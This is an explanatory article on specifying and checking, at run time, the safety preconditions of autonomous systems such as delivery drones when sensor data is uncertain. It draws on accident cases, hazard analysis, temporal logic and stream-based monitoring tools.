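# Specifying and automatically checking the conditions under which an autonomous system may act on uncertain sensor data

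## What a safety precondition is and why sensor error makes it hard to check

A safety precondition is a condition that must hold when an autonomous system takes a given action, or the action may cause harm. The same action can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. A delivery drone, for example, should cut its motors on the ground but must not cut them at 60 metres. Engineers therefore restrict the action with a rule of the form "do A only if P", where P is the precondition.

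Whether P holds depends on the state, which is the set of facts about the system and its surroundings that determine whether the action is safe, such as height, speed and sensor health. The software has no direct access to the state. It has only observations, which are what a sensor, or a program that interprets a sensor, reports about the state. From these it usually computes an estimate, a value for some part of the state, with an error bound or a probability distribution where one is available. So the rule the software runs is closer to "do A only if the observations indicate that P holds". When the sensors err, this rule can allow A when P is false or forbid A when P is true.

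On 16 December 2024, two MK30 delivery drones stopped their propellers in mid-air within four minutes of each other at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, one at 217 feet (66 m) and the other at 183 feet (56 m). According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reading of documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), faulty readings from lidar, a laser ranging sensor, led the software to register a landing. The rule that a drone may cut its motors only on the ground was sound, but the software wrongly registered that the drones were on the ground. The NTSB's probable cause, which RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces, was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The reason for the faulty readings is less certain. Bloomberg reported that the update made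 the lidar more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

Software engineers have a vocabulary for this gap. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, an account of the work of the requirements researcher Michael Jackson, distinguishes a requirement from a specification. A requirement is a statement about the world: the handbrake must come off when the car's engine speeds up. A specification mentions only quantities that the machine shares with the world, the ones it can read or set: if the variable for engine speed has the value "up", set the brake variable to "off". Assumptions connect the two, and the whole argument has the form

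$$\{\text{specification},\ \text{assumptions},\ \text{domain properties}\} \models \text{requirement}$$

where domain properties are facts such as physical laws and the symbol means "together guarantee". If an assumption is false, the software can meet its specification to the letter and the requirement can still fail. In the handbrake example the designers really want the brake to come off when the driver wants to start, and they use engine speed as the sign of that. On a hot day the air conditioning raises the engine speed too. In a check that relies on sensors, much of the weight falls on assumptions about how wrong the sensors can be.

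### Proving in advance and checking in flight

An engineer can try to show that a rule holds before the system runs. In model checking, a standard automatic method, a program checks whether a formal condition holds on every run that a mathematical model of the system allows. The result covers runs that nobody has tried, and getting it puts nobody at risk. But the result is only as reliable as the model. A model of a drone has to include wind, people and failing parts, and a modeller who doesn't know how these behave has to allow for many possibilities. Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that such a model may contain runs that cannot happen in reality, so a verdict from the model alone can mislead.

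Verification at run time covers only the runs that it observes, not every possible run. A monitor is a program or circuit that checks a formal condition while the system runs. It reads a trace, the time-ordered record of observations and actions, and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or inconclusive. A monitor can work without a full model of the system, and it checks the system under the actual wind and sensor conditions of the current run, but it has only the observations to go on. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes the system's path through true states from the trace of observations that the monitor receives. In its example of an aircraft coming in to land, the monitor gets the perceived positions of the vehicles on the ground and never the true ones, so it cannot compute the collision risk directly.

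A verdict can be inconclusive because the condition concerns the future. For example, a finite trace alone cannot confirm that an error will never occur. A verdict can also be inconclusive because the observations fit two states equally well, one where the condition holds and one where it doesn't. The second cause matters far more for preconditions, because a precondition such as "the drone has been low enough for the last second" concerns the past, so waiting does not settle it.

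A design-time proof can show that the software never releases a package unless the monitor's verdict is "satisfied", because that is a property of the code. No such proof can show that the drone will be at 2 metres when it reaches a particular garden next week, so the height has to be checked at run time. Bollig states that run-time checking does not replace analysis in advance, which engineers need to construct the monitor and show that it is correct.

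Run-time checks matter most where proof in advance is not feasible. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe argues that they could protect systems too complex to verify or test fully, including ones that learn, but only if the monitor itself can be trusted. In the usual design, called run-time assurance, the monitor transfers control from an unverified component to a simpler verified one, the fallback, before the system becomes unsafe. Goodloe also reports from experience that the data a condition refers to may not be observable. Engineers then have to add a sensor, change a data format or rewrite the condition, and sometimes the problem stops the project.

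### How observations go wrong

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, separates fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, from faults in which the sensor keeps delivering data but the data are wrong. A timer is enough to detect a fail-stop fault, because the data stop arriving. Wrong data are harder to detect because they still arrive on schedule and in the right format.

Random noise scatters readings around the true value. It is the easiest of these errors to handle, because averaging reduces it and engineers can measure its spread on a bench. A constant bias shifts every reading by the same amount, so averaging does not reduce it. Drift is a bias that grows slowly; *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a dataset of faults in drones' estimates of their own state, traces long-term drift in height to miscalibrated barometers and distance sensors. Some errors also depend on what the vehicle is doing.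 *Real-Time Thermal-Inertial Odometry on Embedded Hardware for High-Speed GPS-Denied Flight* (2026) explains that air rushing past a barometer's opening lowers the pressure there, causing a height error that increases with speed. An error bound measured in a hover may therefore not hold in fast flight.

A stuck sensor repeats one value, which is especially a problem when a precondition requires steadiness, because a height reading stuck at 2 metres looks like a perfect hover. A late reading is wrong if the drone has changed height since the measurement. If a reading is 0.2 seconds old and the drone is climbing at 2 m/s, the drone is already 0.4 m higher than the reading suggests. Even an accurate reading can be damaged on its way to the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, model a channel that can damage a trace by losing a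 reading, repeating it, swapping it with its neighbour or corrupting it. They note that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that gaps in drone telemetry can cause spurious readings which force engineers to tune monitors by hand.

A second sensor helps only to the extent that its errors have a separate cause. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. This helps in designing a check because one origin can affect several sensors at once. Fog, for example, degrades both cameras and lidar, though radar copes with it much better. Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, had two mechanical contact switches besides its lidar and, according to Claims Journal, registered a landing only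 if two of the three sensors agreed. Contact switches and lidar work so differently that the same fault is unlikely to affect both. The newer MK30 has no such switches. Amazon disputes that they would have prevented its crashes, and described the MK30 as safer. Dependence on a single source has led to deaths elsewhere, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where flight-control software acted on one faulty sensor.

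Finally, a correct sensor reading can still lead to a wrong conclusion. A laser altimeter measures the distance to whatever reflects the beam, so over a hedge it gives an accurate distance to the hedge, not to the ground. Self-tests for broken parts won't detect this problem. Standards for road vehicles treat such problems separately from faults. Possenti and colleagues explain that hardware, calibration and software problems count as faults under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning electronics, whereas interference from the environment falls under ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as designed but still isn't good enough.

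### The four outcomes of a check

A check passes or fails, and the condition holds or doesn't, which gives four outcomes. In a correct pass the condition holds and the check passes. In a correct refusal the condition does not hold and the check fails. A false alarm is a check that fails although the condition holds. A missed detection is a check that passes although the condition does not hold, and the Pendleton crashes were missed detections. (Papers on monitoring often write "false positive" for a false alarm, because they count an alarm as the positive result.)

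For a given set of sensors, making a check stricter usually reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. This trade-off remains even if the check ignores measurement uncertainty. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) observes that most tools for monitoring streams of sensor data do not explicitly account for this uncertainty and so may give overconfident verdicts, while methods that carry simple intervals through the calculation tend to be too pessimistic. A designer can also adjust the balance deliberately. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) proposes replacing worst-case bounds with probabilistic ones, which gives fewer false alarms but more missed detections.

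Refusing to act can also be dangerous, as it was when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. According to the official accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wing's lift, would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust needed both shock absorbers compressed. These "on ground" conditions were sensible, since deploying either device in the air could be disastrous. But the crew banked the aircraft against a crosswind, and the right gear touched the runway nine seconds before the left. For those nine seconds the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end of the wet runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

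The investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, including continuing to land with too much speed and tailwind, and treated the design as a contributing factor. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the logic relied on a wrong assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This assumption fails when tyres skim over water. The timeline in the accident report points at least as much to another assumption, that a landed aircraft has its weight on both legs. If P is "both main legs carry weight", the check was correct throughout, but if P is "the aircraft is down and has to stop", its refusal was arguably a false alarm. Better sensors would not have settled whether it was a false alarm, because the problem was the choice of condition.

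### A delivery drone as the running example

Suppose a delivery drone may release its package only if its true height above the ground directly below has been between 0 and 3 m for the whole of the last second. This is close to practice, since the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet (4 m), according to FLYING. Stating a condition about time like this requires a temporal logic, a formal language that can express phrases such as "for the whole of the last second".

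The drone measures its height 10 times a second with both a laser altimeter and a barometer, which infers height from air pressure. The laser height is off by at most 0.3 m and the barometric height by at most 1.5 m. An alternative error model replaces these limits with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and standard deviations of 0.1 m for the laser and 0.5 m for the barometer. In this model, errors are independent between the sensors and from one reading to the next.

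The two models are not interchangeable, even though the hard limits equal three standard deviations. A normal distribution puts about one reading in 370 outside that range, so at 10 readings a second, each sensor would exceed its hard limit about once every 37 seconds.

Now take the simplest possible check, which passes whenever the laser reads between 0 and 3 m. At a single instant, errors within the laser's 0.3 m limit are enough to produce all four outcomes:

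| True height | Laser reading | Height condition | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.6 m | holds | passes | correct pass |
| 3.4 m | 3.3 m | does not hold | fails | correct refusal |
| 2.9 m | 3.1 m | holds | fails | false alarm |
| 3.2 m | 3.0 m | does not hold | passes | missed detection |

The probability of the missed detection in the last row depends heavily on whether the laser's errors are independent. Under the normal model, a drone at 3.2 m gets a laser reading of 3.0 m or less about 2.3% of the time. If it hovers there for a second and the errors are independent, the chance that ten readings in a row all come out that low is about 4 in 10<sup>17</sup>. But a constant bias of −0.2 m, well inside the laser's 0.3 m limit, produces the same ten readings every time.

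The barometer is a weak second check on height. Its possible errors span 3 m, exactly the width of the permitted band, so on its own it could confirm a safe height only by reading exactly 1.5 m. The condition also covers the whole second, but the sensors take readings only every tenth of a second. Without a limit on how fast the drone can climb or sink, those readings can't rule out an unsafe height between them. Refusing whenever there is doubt has drawbacks too, since it leaves the drone hovering over someone's garden with its propellers spinning and its battery draining.

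To build a check for a rule like this one, designers first derive the condition from the ways the action can do harm. No later step will correct a mistake made here, such as the one at Warsaw. They then decide what the system must know before it acts, how to check that its observations agree, how to check the condition when the state is known only approximately, and how the system should respond when a check fails or is inconclusive. Finally, they verify the checker and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

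## Deriving the conditions from hazards and writing them in a formal language

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a systematic way to work out when an action can do harm. It treats a system as controllers, the processes they control and the feedback between them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that older methods looked mainly for broken components, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which the components all work correctly but interact unsafely. The spoiler logic at Warsaw is an example of such an interaction.

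The STPA Handbook, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes, lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. The system can omit it, carry it out when it shouldn't, carry it out at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time. Applied to the delivery drone, these lead to quite different conditions:

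- A release from 20 m can injure someone below, which gives the precondition on height.
- A drone that never releases hovers until its battery runs low, so the designers need a limit on false alarms.
- A gust can lift the drone between the check and the release, so they need a limit on that delay.
- If the hook opens too briefly, the drone may climb away with the package half attached. That gives a precondition for a different action, climbing away.

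Several hazards can also lead to the same condition. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised 146 requirements from the hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress. This produced 117 distinct formal requirements, partly because separate hazards often required the same behaviour.

### The safety claim as a theorem

Rushby, in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), proposes writing parts of a safety argument as theorems of the form

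$$A_1, \ldots, A_n,\ S \vdash C$$

where $A_1$ to $A_n$ are assumptions, $S$ is the design, $C$ is the safety claim, and the symbol $\vdash$ means that the claim on the right follows by proof from what stands on the left. This is much like van Lamsweerde's scheme of specification, assumptions and requirement, but here a program checks the argument. A human reviewer can easily overlook an unstated assumption. An automatic prover cannot complete the proof without it, and a model checker can often produce a counterexample, a run in which the design works as specified and the claim is still false.

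Rushby's worked example is a self-checking pair, in which two computers calculate the same command from the same sensor data and a checker compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the checker raises a fault flag and keeps it raised. Rushby modelled the example very loosely on the fuel computers of the Airbus A340-600. The model omits what the sensors measure and what the control laws calculate, and keeps only the fact that equal inputs give equal outputs. A faulty computer may output any value except the correct one. Rushby gives each computer an error signal that exists only for the analysis, since real faults come with no such signal.

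Rushby first claims that the fault flag goes up whenever either computer is in error. The model checker finds a counterexample in one step: both computers fail at once and output the same wrong value. The claim is provable if only one computer is in error. Rushby therefore adds the assumption that two faulty computers never produce the same output, and the proof succeeds.

The converse claim, that one of the computers is in error whenever the flag is up, also fails, but for a different reason. The flag stays up after a temporary error ends, as the designer intended, so the mistake is in the claim. Rushby restates the claim to cover only the moment when the flag goes up, and the model checker proves it.

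So far the model has simply supplied both computers with the same data. In a real aircraft some mechanism has to distribute the data, and it can fail: one computer may read a weak voltage as a 0 while the other reads it as a 1. Once Rushby adds a distributor that may deliver anything, the model checker finds a run in which the computers receive different inputs and errors make their outputs agree. Finally Rushby states the claim that matters most, that the output is correct unless the flag is up. That fails too, because the distributor can deliver the same wrong data to both computers. The proof needs three assumptions:

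- When both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- When the computers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- When the computers receive the same input, it is the correct input.

Rushby shows that these assumptions are sufficient, and that leaving out any one of them produces a counterexample. They have to be handled differently. The checker can test the assumption about different inputs at run time by comparing the inputs as well as the outputs. No program can directly check that two faulty computers disagree, because the error signals exist only in the model, so designers have to argue for that, for example by pointing to separate power supplies. Comparing the computers can't show whether a shared input is correct, because that depends on the sensors and the wiring. At Pendleton, a second computer given the same faulty lidar readings would presumably have agreed that the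 drone had landed.

Like any proof done in advance, this one is only as reliable as its model. The model checker found the distributor's failures only after Rushby thought to include a distributor in the model.

For the delivery drone, let the claim be that at every release the true height has been between 0 and 3 m for the whole of the last second. Let the design be "release only if every laser reading in the last second was between 0 and 3 m". It is not hard to find counterexamples by hand, and each one calls for an assumption:

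| Counterexample | Assumption it calls for | How to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The laser reads 3.0 m at a true height of 3.2 m | The laser error is at most 0.3 m, and the design allows for it | Bench tests, comparison with the barometer |
| The drone bobs up between two readings | Vertical speed has a limit | Flight controller settings, run-time check |
| The software reuses an old reading | Every reading is recent | Run-time check of timestamps |
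| The beam hits a hedge | The beam reaches the ground | Map, camera or choice of site |
| The hook opens late | The release delay has a limit | Bench tests, hook sensor |

If the drone never climbs or sinks faster than 2 m/s, then between two readings 0.1 seconds apart it can rise at most 0.1 m above the higher of its true heights at those readings.

An assumption becomes a condition to check if it can fail in operation and its failure would show up in the data. The safety case has to support the other assumptions. Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues spent about a year adding monitors to research drones at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), they write that failures in flight often come from unforeseen events that invalidate an assumption, not from errors in the code, which is a practical reason to monitor assumptions.

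### A checklist of conditions

Most of the conditions that come out of such a derivation fall into six kinds. The thresholds here are illustrative.

| Kind of condition | Example for the delivery drone |
|---|---|
| Fact about the world | The height has been between 0 and 3 m for the last second |
| Agreement of observations | The laser and barometric heights differ by at most 1.8 m |
| Quality of the estimate | The error bound on the height is at most 0.3 m |
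| Freshness of data | The newest laser reading is less than 0.2 s old |
| Health of components | The laser passes its self-test |
| Limits of the operating environment | The wind is below 8 m/s and there is no fog |

*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) gives several such conditions for superARTIS, an uncrewed DLR research helicopter. One freshness check raises an alarm if the GPS receiver delivers fewer than 10 updates in 3 seconds. A quality check gives a warning if more than 12 readings within 5 seconds are each based on fewer than nine satellites. The team had seen the need for such checks when they pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard and the GPS speed was wrong by up to 1.5 m/s, mostly because the signals bounced off the surroundings.

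The agreement check compares the GPS position with a position calculated from the accelerometer, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than 0.5 m. The calculation integrates the acceleration twice from the start of the run, so a constant accelerometer bias of only 0.01 m/s² would cause a 0.5 m error in 10 seconds. Without a time limit or a regular reset, a condition like this will produce false alarms even when both sensors are working within their specifications.

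Checks of component health can also be wrong when the component matters most. Rushby cites American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, on 12 May 1997. A monitoring function treated an indicated roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset a data bus. The roll rate was real, and the pilots lost all their instruments while recovering from a major upset. Plausibility limits therefore have to allow for the values that occur in emergencies.

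### Limits of the operating environment

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should operate safely. It consists of ranges for quantities such as wind speed or visibility, and relations between quantities, such as the landing speed an aircraft can use in a given wind. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out that experts can often state the ranges but find many of the relations almost impossible to write down in advance. Christensen and colleagues instead derive the domain from recorded data.

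In their method each recorded state $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines these into a single score for any new state $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The team sets this threshold on held-out data so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of genuine operating states. If they also have examples of states that must lie outside the domain, they narrow the functions near those examples until each one scores low enough to be excluded.

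Christensen and colleagues tested this method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one vertical and one horizontal, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of genuine states, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the inside points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of the domain. In a run-time check, the inside points it rejected would cause false alarms.

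Drawing the smallest convex shape around the data is simpler, but it makes the more dangerous mistake of accepting points outside the domain. The team cut a region out of the vertical system's domain and tested points from it. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of them. The new method wrongly accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once the team supplied the region's points as examples to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem with their method. It finds the conditions in which data are dense, and those conditions are not necessarily safe. If operators often flew in unsafe conditions that happened to cause no accident, the derived domain includes those conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that limits on the whole system do not always match limits on the data that a learned component can handle. For example,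 the weather may be within limits while the camera image is unlike anything in the training data. A check of the operating environment therefore supplements a precondition on height but cannot replace it.

### Past-time and metric temporal logic

Temporal logic replaces everyday phrases about time with operators whose meaning is exact. For preconditions the useful operators look backwards. Let $w$ be the trace, $t$ the present time and $\varphi$ and $\psi$ conditions. Then:

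- $\mathbf{H}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("historically") holds at $t$ if $\varphi$ held at every time from $t-b$ to $t-a$.
- $\mathbf{O}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("once") holds at $t$ if $\varphi$ held at some time from $t-b$ to $t-a$.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("since") holds at $t$ if $\psi$ held at some time from $t-b$ to $t-a$, and $\varphi$ has held at every moment after that.

Without the intervals, this is past-time temporal logic, in which "historically" means "at every moment up to now". The intervals add measured time, which makes the logic metric. For example, "The hook has stayed closed since a self-test within the last 60 seconds" is written $\mathit{closed}\ \mathbf{S}_{[0,60]}\ \mathit{tested}$.

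The matching operators for the future are $\mathbf{G}$ ("globally", at every time in the interval), $\mathbf{F}$ ("finally", at some time) and $\mathbf{U}$ ("until"). A monitor cannot evaluate them immediately, because the readings they refer to do not exist yet. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a tool that turns a condition on a bounded future into one on the past by waiting. In the paper's example, the tool rewrites "if there is a request now, there is a grant within 5 time units" as "if there was a request 5 units ago, there has been a grant at some time in the last 5 units". The two conditions are equivalent, but the verdict arrives 5 units late. This delay is acceptable in a test report but not in a precondition, because the package would already have fallen by the time the verdict arrived.

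### Signal temporal logic and its margin

Signal temporal logic adds numerical comparisons, such as $h \le 3$ for a height $h$ in metres. The drone's precondition is then

$$\varphi = \mathbf{H}_{[0,1]}\,(h \ge 0 \,\wedge\, h \le 3)$$

and the requirement for the whole flight is $\mathbf{G}\,(\mathit{release} \rightarrow \varphi)$: at every moment, if the drone releases its package, $\varphi$ holds.

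Besides a yes or no, this logic gives a number, the margin, which the literature calls robustness and writes as $\rho$. Yamaguchi and colleagues define it step by step, from single comparisons up to whole formulas. For the operators in the drone's rule the definition amounts to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h \le 3) &= 3 - h, \qquad \rho(h \ge 0) = h,\\
\rho(\neg\varphi) &= -\rho(\varphi),\\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) &= \min(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)), \qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi) = \max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)),\\
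\rho(\mathbf{H}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi) &= \text{the smallest value of } \rho(\varphi) \text{ in the window.}
\end{aligned}
$$

A positive margin means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative margin means that the trace violates it. A margin of exactly zero can mean either, because the definition gives "less than 3" and "at most 3" the same margin.

Suppose the heights in the window are 2.9, 2.7 and 2.4 m. Their distances from the upper limit are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 m, and all three are much further from the lower limit. So

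$$\rho(\varphi) = \min(0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.6) = 0.1 \text{ m}.$$

Every height in the window could change by less than 0.1 m without changing the verdict. If these are laser readings, which can be off by 0.3 m, a margin of 0.1 m does not establish that the true height was within the band.

The margin depends only on the worst moment in the window. A drone that was at 2.9 m only briefly gets the same margin as one that stayed there for the whole second. If an engineer also requires the newest reading to be less than 0.2 seconds old, the minimum compares metres with seconds, and the result means little unless someone scales the quantities first.

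The logic also has two conventions for the time between readings. In discrete time, Yamaguchi and colleagues evaluate formulas only at the readings. In continuous time, they assume that each value stays constant until the next reading. Under either convention, a drone that rises above 3 m and drops back between readings satisfies the formula, so choosing a continuous-time monitor doesn't remove the need for a limit on vertical speed.

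### The same rule as a stream program

Stream languages take a different approach. In RTLola, which researchers in Saarbrücken developed, an input stream is a sequence of sensor readings, and an equation defines each output stream from other streams. A trigger is a stream of true and false values, and a true value reports a violation. In the notation that Baumeister and colleagues used for the DLR helicopter, the drone's rule could look like this:

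```
input height: Float32            // laser height in metres
input release_request: Bool

// 1 if the reading is outside the band, otherwise 0
output outside: UInt8 := Int(height < 0.0 || height > 3.0)

output bad  @10Hz := outside.aggregate(over: 1s, using: Σ)
output seen @10Hz := height.aggregate(over: 1s, using: count)
output release_ok @10Hz := bad == 0 && seen >= 10

trigger @10Hz release_request.hold().defaults(to: false) && !release_ok
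    "Release requested without a safe second"
```

Ten times a second, the program counts the out-of-band readings from the last second and the total number of readings that arrived. It permits a release only if no readings were out of band and at least ten arrived. Without the minimum of ten, the program would allow the drone to drop its package from any height if the laser failed, because no readings would arrive and so none would be out of band.

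The trigger can alert an operator, but a release mechanism should wait for `release_ok` to be true. A crashed monitor raises no triggers, so software that treats the absence of a trigger as permission would release the package.

Default values need similar care. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when two successive altitudes differ by more than 10, and uses 0 as the missing earlier altitude at start-up. If the monitor starts while the drone is at 50 m, the first reading causes a false alarm. A default height of 0 would be much worse in a release check, because 0 m lies within the permitted band and a missing reading would therefore satisfy the height condition.

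RTLola's tools analyse the equations before the monitor runs. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tools draw a graph of which stream depends on which. They use the graph to reject programs whose streams depend on one another within a single time step, such as `s := t + 1` together with `t := s`. They also use the graph to calculate how many past values the monitor must store, so engineers know before the flight whether the monitor will run out of memory.

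Signal temporal logic is the shorter notation for a rule like this one, and it also provides the margin. A stream language is more convenient when the condition involves counting, averaging or geometry. Adolf and colleagues had to add floating-point arithmetic and trigonometry to Lola, RTLola's predecessor, to write the properties they needed for drones. They found the monitors very useful for debugging, but called writing the specifications "extremely difficult and expensive".

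### Three verdicts, and conditions that no trace can decide

Bollig's definition of the three verdicts covers both causes of doubt, an unknown future and incomplete observation. It is based on every run of the system that fits the observations so far, including all the ways the run might continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if the condition holds on all of these runs, "violated" if it holds on none, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

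For some conditions, one of the definite verdicts is impossible. The table assumes that the monitor observes everything relevant and uses no information about how the system behaves.

| Condition | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every release follows a safe second | no | yes |
| The drone lands at some point | yes | no |
| The drone returns to base again and again, forever | no | no |
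| The drone lands within 600 seconds | yes | yes |
| The height was in the band for the last second | yes | yes |

One unsafe release refutes the first condition, but no number of safe releases can confirm it. No finite trace can confirm or refute the condition about returning to base, because the drone might keep returning forever or never return again. Adding a deadline makes a condition decidable, though the monitor may have to wait until the deadline for its answer. In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a monitoring library that accepts only conditions with such time limits, and they suggest using a sufficiently large limit when the designer has none in mind.

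A monitor can sometimes use knowledge of the system to decide a condition that it could not decide from the trace alone. If the drone carries only one package and has released it safely, no unsafe release can follow on that flight. A monitor whose model includes the one-package limit can then return "satisfied" immediately.

With numerical margins, a monitor can report the remaining uncertainty as an interval of possible final margins. Suppose a drone must stay below 3 m for the next second, and after half a second its highest reading is 2.6 m. The final margin can't exceed 0.4 m, but it could still become negative. The library by Thomsen and colleagues returns "satisfied" once the lower end of the interval is above zero and "violated" once the upper end is below zero.

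In Bollig's framework, a definite verdict is permanent because it concerns the run as seen from its beginning. A precondition, however, needs a new verdict at every moment. If the height was in the band for the second before 14:00:00, that will always be true, but it doesn't permit a release at 14:00:05.

### NASA's route from English to a running monitor

Few safety engineers write temporal logic by hand. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a chain of NASA tools that turns requirements written in restricted English into monitors for ICAROUS, software for flying drones without constant human supervision. The example requirement is that a drone in flight stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from another aircraft.

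An engineer enters the requirement in FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, whose restricted English has fixed fields. The fields give the mode in which the requirement applies, any condition that activates it, the component responsible, the word "shall", the timing and the required response. The example comes out roughly as follows:

```
in flight_mode aircraft shall always satisfy
  (horizontal_intruder_distance > 250 | vertical_intruder_distance > 50)
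```

FRET translates this into future-time and past-time temporal logic and draws a diagram of when the requirement applies, so that the engineer can compare it with what they intended. Another tool, Ogma, turns the past-time formula into a program for Copilot, a stream-based monitoring framework. Copilot then generates C code that uses a predictable amount of memory and time. Ogma also generates the application that passes the necessary data from ICAROUS to the monitor.

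Even this small example contains a mistake. The condition is "at least 250 feet" in English but "more than 250 feet" in the formula, so the two versions differ at exactly 250 feet. The difference is harmless here, but the same mistake in a condition on the number of satellites would shift the limit by a whole satellite.

The names in a FRET requirement are arbitrary, so someone has to match `horizontal_intruder_distance` to an actual signal in ICAROUS, and that signal includes the sensor's errors. The planned monitors alert an operator to a violation but do not block an action in advance. In *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), which describes the same tools on robots, the generated monitor calls a handler function when it finds a violation, and the user has to write that function. The project was still in progress when Dutle and colleagues published. One unsolved problem was that operators normally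 install ICAROUS once and then change only its settings, whereas new requirements mean putting newly generated code on the aircraft before each flight.

### How a specification goes wrong

A formula can be precise and pass every tool's checks but still express the wrong condition. One cause is a missing assumption, as in Rushby's pair before the distributor was added, and on Flight 903, where the roll-rate limit held only in ordinary flight.

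"If A then B" is vacuously true whenever A is false, so a test flight without a release satisfies every rule about releases and provides no evidence about any of them. A positive margin can hide this. Yamaguchi and colleagues discuss a system that must answer each request signal of 3 or more with a grant signal of 3 or more within 5 time units. In one of their traces, the request never reaches 3. The ordinary margin is +1, but it only measures how far the input was from counting as a request. Their tool can also calculate a margin over the outputs alone, with the inputs held fixed. For this trace that margin is infinite, which indicates that the trace did not test the rule.

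The drone's formula can hold vacuously just after the monitor starts, because Yamaguchi and colleagues define the temporal operators over only the part of the window for which a trace exists. "For the whole of the last second" may then cover a single reading, and one reading of 2 m satisfies $\varphi$. A monitor that restarts in flight would then permit a release almost immediately. Requiring ten readings, as the stream program does, prevents this.

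Ambiguity about timing usually comes from the English wording. Perez (2023) asks how to formalize the requirement that an autopilot whose airspeed drops below 100 m/s bring it back above 100 m/s in less than 10 seconds. The formula depends on details that the sentence leaves open: whether the speed must then stay above 100 m/s or a second drop restarts the clock, and whether the autopilot has failed if the flight ends 5 seconds after the drop with the speed still low.

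Chakraborty and colleagues had this problem throughout their requirements for a dressing robot. They replaced "timely" with "within 5 ticks" of the system clock in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another, and "a high level of accuracy" with a probability of at least 0.9. They settled the numbers with an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory, and spent about 10 hours over 10 weeks clarifying unclear requirements.

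The word "before" can make a precondition weaker than intended. One of the dressing robot's requirements is that an internal validation pass before the robot confirms that it has found the right garment. In FRET, "before" requires only that the validation pass at some earlier point. That is reasonable for a garment, because its identity doesn't change. For the drone, however, "the height check shall pass before release" would allow a release at 20 m if the check had passed a minute earlier near the ground.

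Requirements can also conflict. If one rule forbids release above 3 m and another forbids flying below 4 m over a garden, the drone can obey both only by never delivering there. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents an automatic method for checking whether any behaviour can satisfy a set of formulas. Such a method would not detect the conflict from these two rules alone, because never delivering satisfies both. The engineer has to add the requirement that a delivery takes place there.

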